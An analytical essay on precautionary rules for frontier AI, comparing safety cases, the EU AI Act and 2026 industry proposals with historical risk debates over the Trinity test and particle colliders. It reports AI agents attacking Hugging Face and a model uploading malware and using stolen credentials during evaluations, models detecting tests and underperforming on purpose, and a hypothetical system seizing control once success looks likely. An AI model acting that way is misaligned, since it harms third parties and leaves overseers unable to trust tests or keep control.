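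*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs. The documentation must explain how the company trains the model to behave as intended, confines it and monitors it. Another member of the team then writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the people in charge of the run must answer it. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. This is a serious procedure, although the vetoes belong to executives of the company that wants to train the model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of use.

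The standard a safety case must meet is less clear. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic sketched such cases and wrote that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, and that a case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Someone would then have to decide how high that limit may be, the question Aaronson answered with his Faust parameter.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

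The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Systemic risk means a risk of significant effects on the EU market, or of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, that can spread widely as other companies build on the model. If training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the law presumes this risk without requiring evidence that the particular model is dangerous, though the developer may argue otherwise.

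The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer doesn't need permission to train or sell the model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand changes or have a model withdrawn, but it must justify either step, so part of the burden of proof stays with the regulator. The Act is fairly mild as a precautionary rule. Its extra duties begin at ten times the computation at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training.

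OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit these duties and a Californian law (OpenAI, 2026). It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Under the framework, OpenAI applies its risk procedures to released models, and to internal models only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight. Duties that begin at release can come too late, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation.

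### Proposals from late 2026

In the last months of 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies, one of them Anthropic, called for stricter rules. In October, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that safety advocates thought the company's draft law would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic had promised to revise it.

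Anthropic's chief executive published his own outline on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger from AI depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it. He wants laws that require risk assessments before training and deployment, and independent tests that can block an unsafe model. *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (Gupta) reports that he also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build its successor. He calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*), but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

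OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested on 22 November that developers agree on limits on model intelligence and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Eight days later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to Anews'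 *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of *p* has a perplexity of 1/*p*, so a probability of one in eight gives a score of 8, and lower scores are better. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki admits the scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without approaching a limit based on perplexity alone, which is why OpenAI would combine it with other evaluations. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. One candidate may be the joint standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form by early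 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

| Rule or proposal | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Profound harm to society, including loss of control | A threat, without proof | No training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months; shared safety protocols | Developers |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Harms from lost freedoms to extinction | A threat, without proof | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support | Whoever wants to build it |
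| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Permanent loss of human control, probably extinction | A 10% chance is more than enough | Limits on training and research until the danger has passed | Whoever wants to lift the limits |
| OpenAI, capability thresholds | Severe harm that is sudden or impossible to remedy | A plausible, measurable danger and a model that reaches the threshold | Safeguards before deployment, and for Critical models during development | The company, which judges its own evidence |
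| OpenAI, safety documentation, September 2026 | Harm from misaligned models | None for the particular model; every frontier run is covered | No further training without documentation and review | The team that trains the model |
| EU AI Act | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Developers for the assessment, the Commission for restrictions |
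| Amodei, November 2026 | Serious misuse or loss of control | A frontier model, before any harm | Assessments, tests that can block a model, and a waiting period | Developers, with outside checks |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Loss of human control over the future | A model about to pass an agreed limit | No progress past the limit without sufficient safeguards | Developers |

### Stopping or continuing while nobody knows

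Suppose a company has trained a model and the safety tests are inconclusive. Under a prohibition with exit conditions, the company may not build a stronger model, because nobody has shown that it would be safe, whereas under a threshold rule the company may keep building stronger models until someone finds a dangerous ability.

Threshold rules and prohibitions also require different evidence. To deploy a model above a threshold, a company has to show that certain safeguards work for that model. To end a prohibition on superintelligence, someone has to show that people can safely build a kind of system nobody has built before, which is much harder. But a threshold rule fails if testers miss the ability that triggers it or if that ability appears between tests, while a prohibition doesn't depend on testers noticing it.

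A small change can bring a threshold rule close to a prohibition. If a company must add safeguards as soon as a model *may* be dangerous, as OpenAI did with Astra, inconclusive test results count against the model. OpenAI's November proposal goes further and would require a developer that reached an agreed limit to stop there until it met the milestone. This is a prohibition with an exit condition, but it is much milder than the draft treaty because developers could keep building stronger models until they reached the limit, whereas the treaty's ceiling is below models that already exist.

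### Evidence that could end a prohibition

The scientific consensus that the Statement requires is a long way off. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. "Broad" consensus need not be unanimous, so governments could appoint an international panel and define consensus as, say, nine in ten members putting the risk below a stated figure two years in a row. Without such a definition, each side could decide for itself whether the condition had been met.

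Scher and colleagues suggest that a strong field of alignment research with years of success in solving problems, and an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, might persuade a panel. They also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Researchers could start building the track record with existing models. At present they cannot say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, users can get around its restrictions fairly easily, and models exploit flaws in the way developers score them. Fixing these faults and correctly predicting how new models would behave in unfamiliar situations would be good evidence that researchers understood the models.

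That evidence would still be about relatively weak systems. Scher and colleagues expect far tougher problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, where humanity could not recover from a failure. A panel would therefore need a well-tested theory of why the methods carry over to stronger systems, or a way to check them in stages. For example, the coalition could triple its limit on computation after each round of successful predictions and stop if a prediction failed. Each step would carry some risk, and experts disagree about how much any test can establish.

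Public support is easier to measure, through polls or votes, although Häggström's problem of who should vote remains. Scher and colleagues do not include public support among their suggested conditions. Under their draft, an executive council makes the decisions, and at first its only members are the United States and China.

### Whether the ban would be permanent

Opponents can object that conditions like these amount to a permanent ban, because some experts will always disagree and the most persuasive evidence would come from systems that the ban forbids. Governments could also add more conditions. Scher and colleagues note that world leaders may want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power before lifting the restrictions, and no government has ever fully resolved either problem. A halt that produces no useful knowledge also has no quasi-option value, so the economic argument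 for waiting would not support it.

Supporters can reply that the length of the halt depends on how hard the problem is. Similarly, a medicine that keeps failing its trials stays unlicensed, but drug licensing laws do not ban it. Evidence should come early if alignment is easy, and if researchers still have none after decades, that is a good reason not to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues add that their draft allows a long halt without requiring one. They think about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They want few countries to have a say in changing the terms, so that the agreement can adapt.

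The comparison with medicines works only in part, because nobody has told AI developers what would count as success, and the draft treaty would forbid some of the trials. The objection is therefore strong against the Statement, which doesn't specify a test or who would judge the results. It is weaker against a treaty with a named panel, limits that rise in stages and a fixed date for review. If the prohibition expires on that date unless governments renew it, its supporters have to make their case again. The burden of persuading governments falls on its opponents if it continues until lifted.

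Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill in the US Congress that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams. Casar describes its target as AI "too powerful for humans to control". If a law defined the banned systems that way, a superintelligent system would be legal if its developer proved that people could control it, whereas a definition based on intelligence alone would ban it regardless.

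## How much evidence of danger makes going ahead reckless

A prohibition stops work on a possibly dangerous system while the evidence is inconclusive, and a threshold rule lets the work continue. To choose between them, people have to decide how much evidence of danger is enough to stop the work. Physicists have faced this question about experiments that some people feared could destroy the world, first with the atomic bomb in 1945 and later with two particle colliders, which started up in 2000 and 2008. The arguments for safety varied a lot in quality, and some of the mistakes in them would be easy to repeat with AI.

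### The Trinity test

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked his colleagues at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. If a bomb made the surrounding air hot enough for fusion, the energy released might heat the air next to it enough to fuse too, spreading the reaction around the world. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) recounts the episode through a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, a fusion expert who was there. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did some calculations and found such a reaction "incredibly unlikely".

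Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in full in a Los Alamos report of 1946. The Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, had taken place in July 1945, so the project's leaders had to rely on earlier calculations, which Bethe considered conclusive. Häggström writes as if the leaders had the report before the test.

A nuclear fire can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it, so the report compares the two rates. The region gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists assumed a rate close to the highest they thought possible. The region loses energy because electrons take it from the hot nuclei and radiate it. Air is transparent to this radiation, so most of it escapes without heating the air.

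At every temperature, the air would lose more energy than it gained. The margin was smallest at around a hundred billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the centre of the sun, but even then the loss would be about 1.6 times the gain. A bomb would also have to heat a ball of air nearly 60 metres in radius to that temperature, because the particles from the reaction would escape from a smaller one. This would require completely consuming over a thousand tonnes of nuclear fuel, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a larger ball, the radiation would take even more energy from the electrons on its way out, through the Compton effect.

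The three physicists admitted that the air might burn in a more complicated way they had not modelled. They ended by writing that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". Häggström finds this far from reassuring. But the physicists had assumed the most dangerous value for any number they were unsure of, so errors in those numbers would mostly have made the real margin wider. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, whose comments Horgan prints, another group repeated the analysis in 1951 and reached essentially the same conclusion. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that a runaway reaction in the ocean would require 20 times as much deuterium as the water contains and a bomb of 200 million megatons.

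### Three in a million

The best-known number came from Compton. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have cancelled the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above a certain level, and that the calculated chance was slightly below it. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) and Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* give this level as three in a million. Horgan gives it as one in three million, nine times smaller. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

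Neither figure is likely to have come from a real calculation. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, points out that no one could derive a probability from the 1946 report. In 2000 he asked Bethe, through an intermediary, about Compton's number. Bethe thought it was far too large and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, since Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account.

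Buck also quoted Compton as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so Nazi rule was no longer the alternative to going ahead.

Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain at the time that the bomb would not ignite the air or sea. Soon after the war he was a little more guarded, telling a Senate committee that this seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported. Wellerstein suspects that by 1991, when Bethe spoke to Horgan, he was tired of the subject and played down how much people had worried in 1945.

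### Cosmic rays and colliders

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Before it opened in 2000, some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a speck of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary atoms lack. If strangelets were stable and had a negative charge, one might absorb nearby nuclei and grow until it had converted the whole Earth into strange matter. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to doubt this, but nobody understood strange matter well, so they also looked for evidence in nature.

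Cosmic rays are natural particles that strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars, often with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could create a dangerous strangelet, the Moon should have been destroyed long ago, but it has lasted 4.5 billion years.

The comparison isn't exact because a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so any strangelet would fly off at high speed and probably pass through ordinary matter. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and could leave a slow strangelet behind. Arnon Dar and two colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strangelets from these collisions would eventually end up in stars and destroy them. From the observed rate of exploding stars, Dar's group calculated that ten years of running RHIC had at most a one-in-50-million chance of causing a catastrophe.

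Brookhaven relied on a report by a team led by Wit Busza, which used the survival of the Moon to estimate upper limits on the probability of a catastrophe. These ranged from about one in five billion to about one in 10,000, depending on the assumptions, and the team wrote that even the weaker limits left "a comfortable margin of error". *The Black Hole Case* (2009) gives the weakest limit as one in 5,000 and remarks that few people would find that comfortable when the downside is the destruction of the Earth.

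Kent argues that the physicists ignored the size of the loss. A one-in-50-million chance of killing six billion people amounts to 120 expected deaths, and he thinks no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Dar's group also claimed that the collider could run safely for 500 million years, although its own limit allowed a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time. Alvaro de Rujula, a member of the group, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

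To find an acceptable limit, Kent started from British rules on nuclear waste, which allow at most a one-in-a-million yearly risk of an event that would kill about five people. Killing everyone would be about a billion times worse, so a consistent rule would cap the risk at 10^−15 a year. Counting future generations would lower this to 10^−22.

Busza's team withdrew its reassuring remarks after hearing from Kent and tightened its limits by a factor of ten. The weakest revised limit still allowed 60,000 expected deaths. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked the government to approve the collider again on the basis of the revised paper, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original.

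Kent says that these figures are upper limits, not estimates. The Moon would also have survived if the risk were zero, and he thinks it is zero if current theory is correct. Busza's team considered the theoretical arguments sufficient without the limits. Kent is right that the limits alone were not reassuring, but no collider could meet his own standard, because to show that a risk is below 10^−15, physicists would need an argument with almost no chance of containing a mistake.

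### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this problem into a formula. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the chance on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. Let *X* mean that the catastrophe happens, *A* that the argument is sound and ¬*A* that it is flawed. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*|¬*A*) × P(¬*A*)

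The report gives only P(*X*|*A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

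Serious scientific mistakes are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The strangelet argument by Dar's group had about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of containing an error. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose fallout killed a Japanese fisherman, produced an explosion of 15 megatons. Los Alamos scientists had expected 4 to 8 megatons because they overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

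The RHIC argument turned out to have a flaw. In 2005, five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They used data on when planets formed to correct for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

The hardest number to estimate is P(*X*|¬*A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Most flawed safety arguments are about things that are safe anyway. The table shows how much the overall chance of catastrophe depends on this number when a report puts the risk at one in a billion.

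| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |

The formula therefore shows that a single argument can't establish that a risk is tiny, but it doesn't show that the risk is large. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests that the safety assessment for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) had something like a one-in-10 or one-in-100 chance of being wrong, and that this chance makes up most of the upper bound on the collider's risk. The upper bound is correct, but the actual risk could be far lower.

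A better remedy is to add independent arguments. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano did something similar in 2008 when they addressed the fear that the LHC would create a black hole. They argued that any such black hole would evaporate under several different theories. If it didn't evaporate, it would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth. If it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, either it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

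Ord and colleagues praised this approach but still wanted more work before the collider started. They supposed that the public would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of catastrophe if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued that it was.

As with Manson's imagined catastrophes, a danger counts in this reasoning only if someone can explain how it might come about. Some people object that the reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it is perfectly safe. Ord and colleagues answer that a falling pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so.

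### What experts expect from advanced AI

AI developers have no energy balance to calculate, because no theory predicts how capable a system must be before it can escape control. They also have no equivalent of cosmic rays, which provide evidence from billions of natural trials. Häggström compares the last sentence of the 1946 report with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and added that further research was needed. The wording is similar, but the physicists had shown that a nuclear fire would lose energy even on extreme assumptions, while OpenAI had only tested the model and seen it fail.

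Without a theory, people fall back on expert opinion. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those it had invited. It asked some of them how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%, and it was also 5% in a group asked only about the next hundred years. A third group was asked how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause such an outcome, and its median was 10%. It makes little sense for this figure to be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. The researchers were evidently expressing how worried they were, not reporting a calculated probability.

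A 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute produced lower estimates. It included 80 experts on various global risks and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting near-term events. The experts' median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly converged. It is unclear which group deserves more trust, since skill at predicting next year's elections may not carry over to an unprecedented event. Both exercises also predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

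Even the superforecasters' figure is about 190,000 times the limit that Kent considered unacceptable for RHIC, and it amounts to some 30 million expected deaths. Advanced AI may bring much larger benefits than a physics experiment, so the acceptable risk may also be larger. Aaronson's Faust parameter of 2%, for example, lies between the two medians.

Some skeptics think all these numbers are far too high. The essay in Persuasion argues that AI systems will not "grow their own goals", and that the idea of machines deciding to exterminate people comes from science fiction. It also argues that computers have become easier to understand, since anyone can now read a chatbot's reasoning as it works. This is less reassuring than it would otherwise be, because the displayed reasoning may be incomplete.

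The point about goals is serious, because a system without goals of its own would have no reason to resist correction. But Häggström's argument doesn't require goals to arise on their own, since developers deliberately train systems to pursue objectives, and the training may instil slightly different ones from those they intended. Häggström also cites laboratory experiments in which models behaved in ways their developers had tried to train out of them. These results make the mechanism more credible, but they provide little evidence about how likely it is to end in extinction.

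Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Some papers defined dangerous AI as AI that has become conscious, and others calculated tipping points from speculative assumptions about growth. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to how companies and governments use AI now. Their review is a good reason to distrust precise predictions of doom, but it isn't evidence that the probability of doom is very low, since a danger can be real even if most people write about it badly. They also ran their search in September 2024 and excluded the blogs, books and reports where much of this debate takes place.

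Suppose a developer's safety case puts the risk of catastrophe from a new system at one in a million. If there is a 10% chance that the safety case is flawed, and a 5% risk of catastrophe if it is, the flawed-argument formula gives an overall risk of about 0.5%, far above the developer's figure. With colliders, physicists had strong theoretical reasons to expect no disaster even if a safety case was flawed. Without comparable reasons for AI, a flaw in the safety case matters much more.

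### Why passing safety tests proves little

Safety cases for AI rely heavily on tests, and every set of tests is finite. If a model passes 10,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than about once in 3,300 uses. A failure rate just below this limit would still mean about 30,000 failures a day in a product with 100 million daily uses. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Häggström notes that users kept discovering new abilities in leading models for many months after release, so the testers had evidently missed some of what the models could do.

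It is more troubling if a model can tell when developers are testing it, because it could then behave well in tests and differently elsewhere, or hide an ability by deliberately doing badly. In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one 83% of the time, and people did so 92% of the time. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to recognizing tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, which a large panel of experts wrote for governments, said that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that this made testing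 before release less reliable.

A passed test is much weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and a safe model always passes. If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 0.5%. If a dangerous model recognises most tests and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 4.5%.

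Testing can also be dangerous, because people have to run the model and interact with it before they know whether it is safe. Häggström worries about a model that is good enough at manipulation to win over its testers. The danger of testing is no longer just theoretical, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026.

Failing a test is much more informative than passing one, so Häggström goes too far when he concludes that the whole procedure is circular and, strictly speaking, useless. If a model does something dangerous in a test, it is capable of doing it, and OpenAI held back its largest training run partly because of such evidence. Tests are therefore a good way to find reasons to stop, but a poor way to show that it is safe to continue, which is what a strong precautionary rule requires.

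### A test for recklessness

The legal definition of recklessness requires someone to disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and it is hard to apply when nobody can say how large the risk is. One way around this is to look at how people have dealt with their ignorance. Going ahead with an unknown risk of catastrophe is reckless if four conditions hold:

1. Someone has described a credible mechanism by which the action could cause the catastrophe.
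2. The people responsible could investigate it first, in a way that might change their decision, and they haven't done so.
3. They know this.
4. The people exposed to the danger have not agreed to it.

Chlorofluorocarbons show why a known mechanism of harm matters. Chemists introduced them as refrigerants around 1930, and nobody suspected that they could damage the ozone layer until Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained how in 1974. Manufacturers were not reckless before then, even though the danger was real, but a manufacturer that expanded production afterwards without investigating would have been reckless.

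The second condition excuses people in an emergency. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth next month, a government could launch an untested weapon at it without being reckless. This condition also needs the words "might change their decision", because scientists can always do more research. By the time of the Trinity test, Bethe had good reason to think that further calculations would only confirm the result, so he was not reckless.

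Compton may have been reckless. If Buck quoted him correctly, he believed there was a real chance of ending human life. Bethe said Compton had not seen the calculations, although he could easily have asked for them. Recklessness depends on what a person knew and believed when he acted, so it doesn't matter here that the air was never going to burn. Brookhaven's managers were less culpable, since they had commissioned a review and had strong theoretical grounds for confidence. But they were careless with the public's trust when they left the faulty version of the review on their website.

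A company could get around the requirement of knowledge by avoiding learning about a danger. Courts often treat people who deliberately avoid the truth as if they knew it, and the same should apply here. The condition about agreement excludes very little, since hardly anyone asks the public to agree to a global risk. It mainly exempts dangers that people choose to take on themselves, as test pilots and patients in drug trials do.

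Leading AI companies clearly meet three of the conditions, at least in part. Bostrom and others have described a mechanism in detail, and many experts find it credible. The companies' leaders know about the danger. Häggström points out that Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and that he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The public has not agreed to take this risk.

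The verdict therefore depends on whether the companies investigate enough before each step. They do run tests, and a company that pauses training when the results are worrying is behaving much better than one that ignores them. But researchers still have plenty of useful work to do on existing models, and some of it could easily change a decision to build a far more capable system. A developer that trains such a system before doing this work meets all four conditions. One that releases a model only slightly stronger than those already in use may not, because people have more relevant experience to go on.

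Supporters of rapid development can object that the four conditions ignore what people lose by waiting. This is the best objection, because recklessness in law also depends on whether the risk is justified. Bostrom would say that a patient with a failing heart can't wait for perfect knowledge. But even in his basic model, it is often better to wait while research lowers the risk. A large benefit can justify a shorter investigation, but not skipping it altogether.

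Developers could make it much harder to justify calling them reckless by adopting Kent's proposal for colliders. He wanted scientists to agree on an acceptable level of risk long before an experiment, and to include experts with no stake in the experiment when deciding whether the evidence was good enough. Brookhaven did neither, and its advisers calculated limits on the risk before judging those limits comfortable. An AI company that sets its standard after seeing its test results would be open to the same criticism.

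## Whether mistakes with advanced AI can be corrected, and whether a halt can be undone

A developer that investigates too little may still avoid a disaster if it can repair its mistakes. Supporters of gradual deployment think AI developers usually can. Their opponents expect that, once systems are capable enough, a single mistake will leave nobody able to repair it. Similarly, halting work in order to learn more makes sense only if people can restart it more easily than they could withdraw the technology.

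### What undoing each step would take

Training a model is the easiest step to undo. It produces files containing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A developer with the only copies can delete them or lock them away, but it has to find them all. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, the company had reports by 23 July that everything using the models mainly responsible was shut down, but on 29 July it found another saved version still in use.

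Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't undo the release by locking away its own copies. Governments could order websites to remove the files and punish people who use them, but this would mostly stop people who obey the law. The best remaining option is to protect whatever others might attack with the model. Publication can also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the intrusion, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company ran an openly published model on its own machines instead.

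An operator can disconnect a model from a tool such as a web browser in seconds, but can't always reverse what the model has already done with it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The library's security system removed it after about an hour. By then 15 computers had run it, and the model had used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's systems. Even if the company changes its passwords, any data stolen from it will no longer be secret.

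Economic dependence takes longer to undo, and it usually builds up through decisions that are each sensible. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 events from the intrusion, which took hours instead of the usual days. A company that always worked this way would soon have few people who could do the analysis by hand. To reverse this, it would have to hire and train staff for years while its rivals kept using the faster method. If the company would go bankrupt before it finished, its dependence is irreversible in the practical sense.

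Losing control of a system is the hardest step to undo. In September 2026 a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Operators can recover if the system runs only on machines they can switch off. If it has copied itself elsewhere, they have to find every copy, and they may never find them all if the system is also much more capable than they are. Hunt quotes a 2025 warning from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, that the worst case was a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control".

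### The case for learning by gradual deployment

In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether humanity could survive its own technology. He thought that nobody could separate useful techniques from dangerous ones in advance, and that the only safeguard was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) agrees that people have handled such problems surprisingly well so far.

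Altman made a similar case for AI in early 2023, arguing that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt, and that developers learn best by releasing systems, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. Aviation became safe in roughly this way. Investigators worked out why each aircraft had crashed, manufacturers changed the design, and the next aircraft was safer. Engineers would have found few of these faults if they had waited to build aircraft until they could prove that flying was safe.

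This method works only if people survive each failure and can learn from it. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", which are cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage, such as releasing a deadly pathogen. The only defence against some of them may be to suppress the research that leads to them. He thinks superintelligence would speed up their discovery, so a system that does exactly what it is told could be as dangerous as one that escapes human control. If he is right, even a developer with full control of its system could release knowledge that nobody can take back.

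### The case that there is only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't learn to control superintelligence by trial and error, because they can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over. The methods then have to work on the first system that could take over, because if they fail, nobody will be able to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair once it has left. The comparison is good, although engineers know much more about conditions in space than anyone knows about superintelligence.

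The argument is stronger if the dangerous stage arrives quickly. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicts that systems with human-level generality will probably lead to superintelligence soon afterwards. It cites the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and could play better than any human three days later.

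Go is an unusually favourable case, because its rules are fixed and a program can play millions of games against itself. Scientific research often has to wait for experiments. Nielsen expects superintelligence to remove many such bottlenecks but also to run into new ones. MIRI's better argument is that computer systems are easy to expand, since a developer can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

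The main disagreement is about continuity. Gradual deployment works only if each system resembles the next closely enough that a correction to one still works on the other, and if there is enough time between them to make the correction. Steady growth in ability doesn't guarantee this resemblance. Suppose a system would try to seize control only if it had a better than even chance of success. It would behave well when its chance was 10% or 40%, then try to seize control at 51%. Its ability would have grown smoothly, but all the reassuring evidence would have come from below the threshold.

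That example assumes a system with good judgement and a settled plan. A less careful one would try too early and get caught, and its developer could learn from the attempt.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

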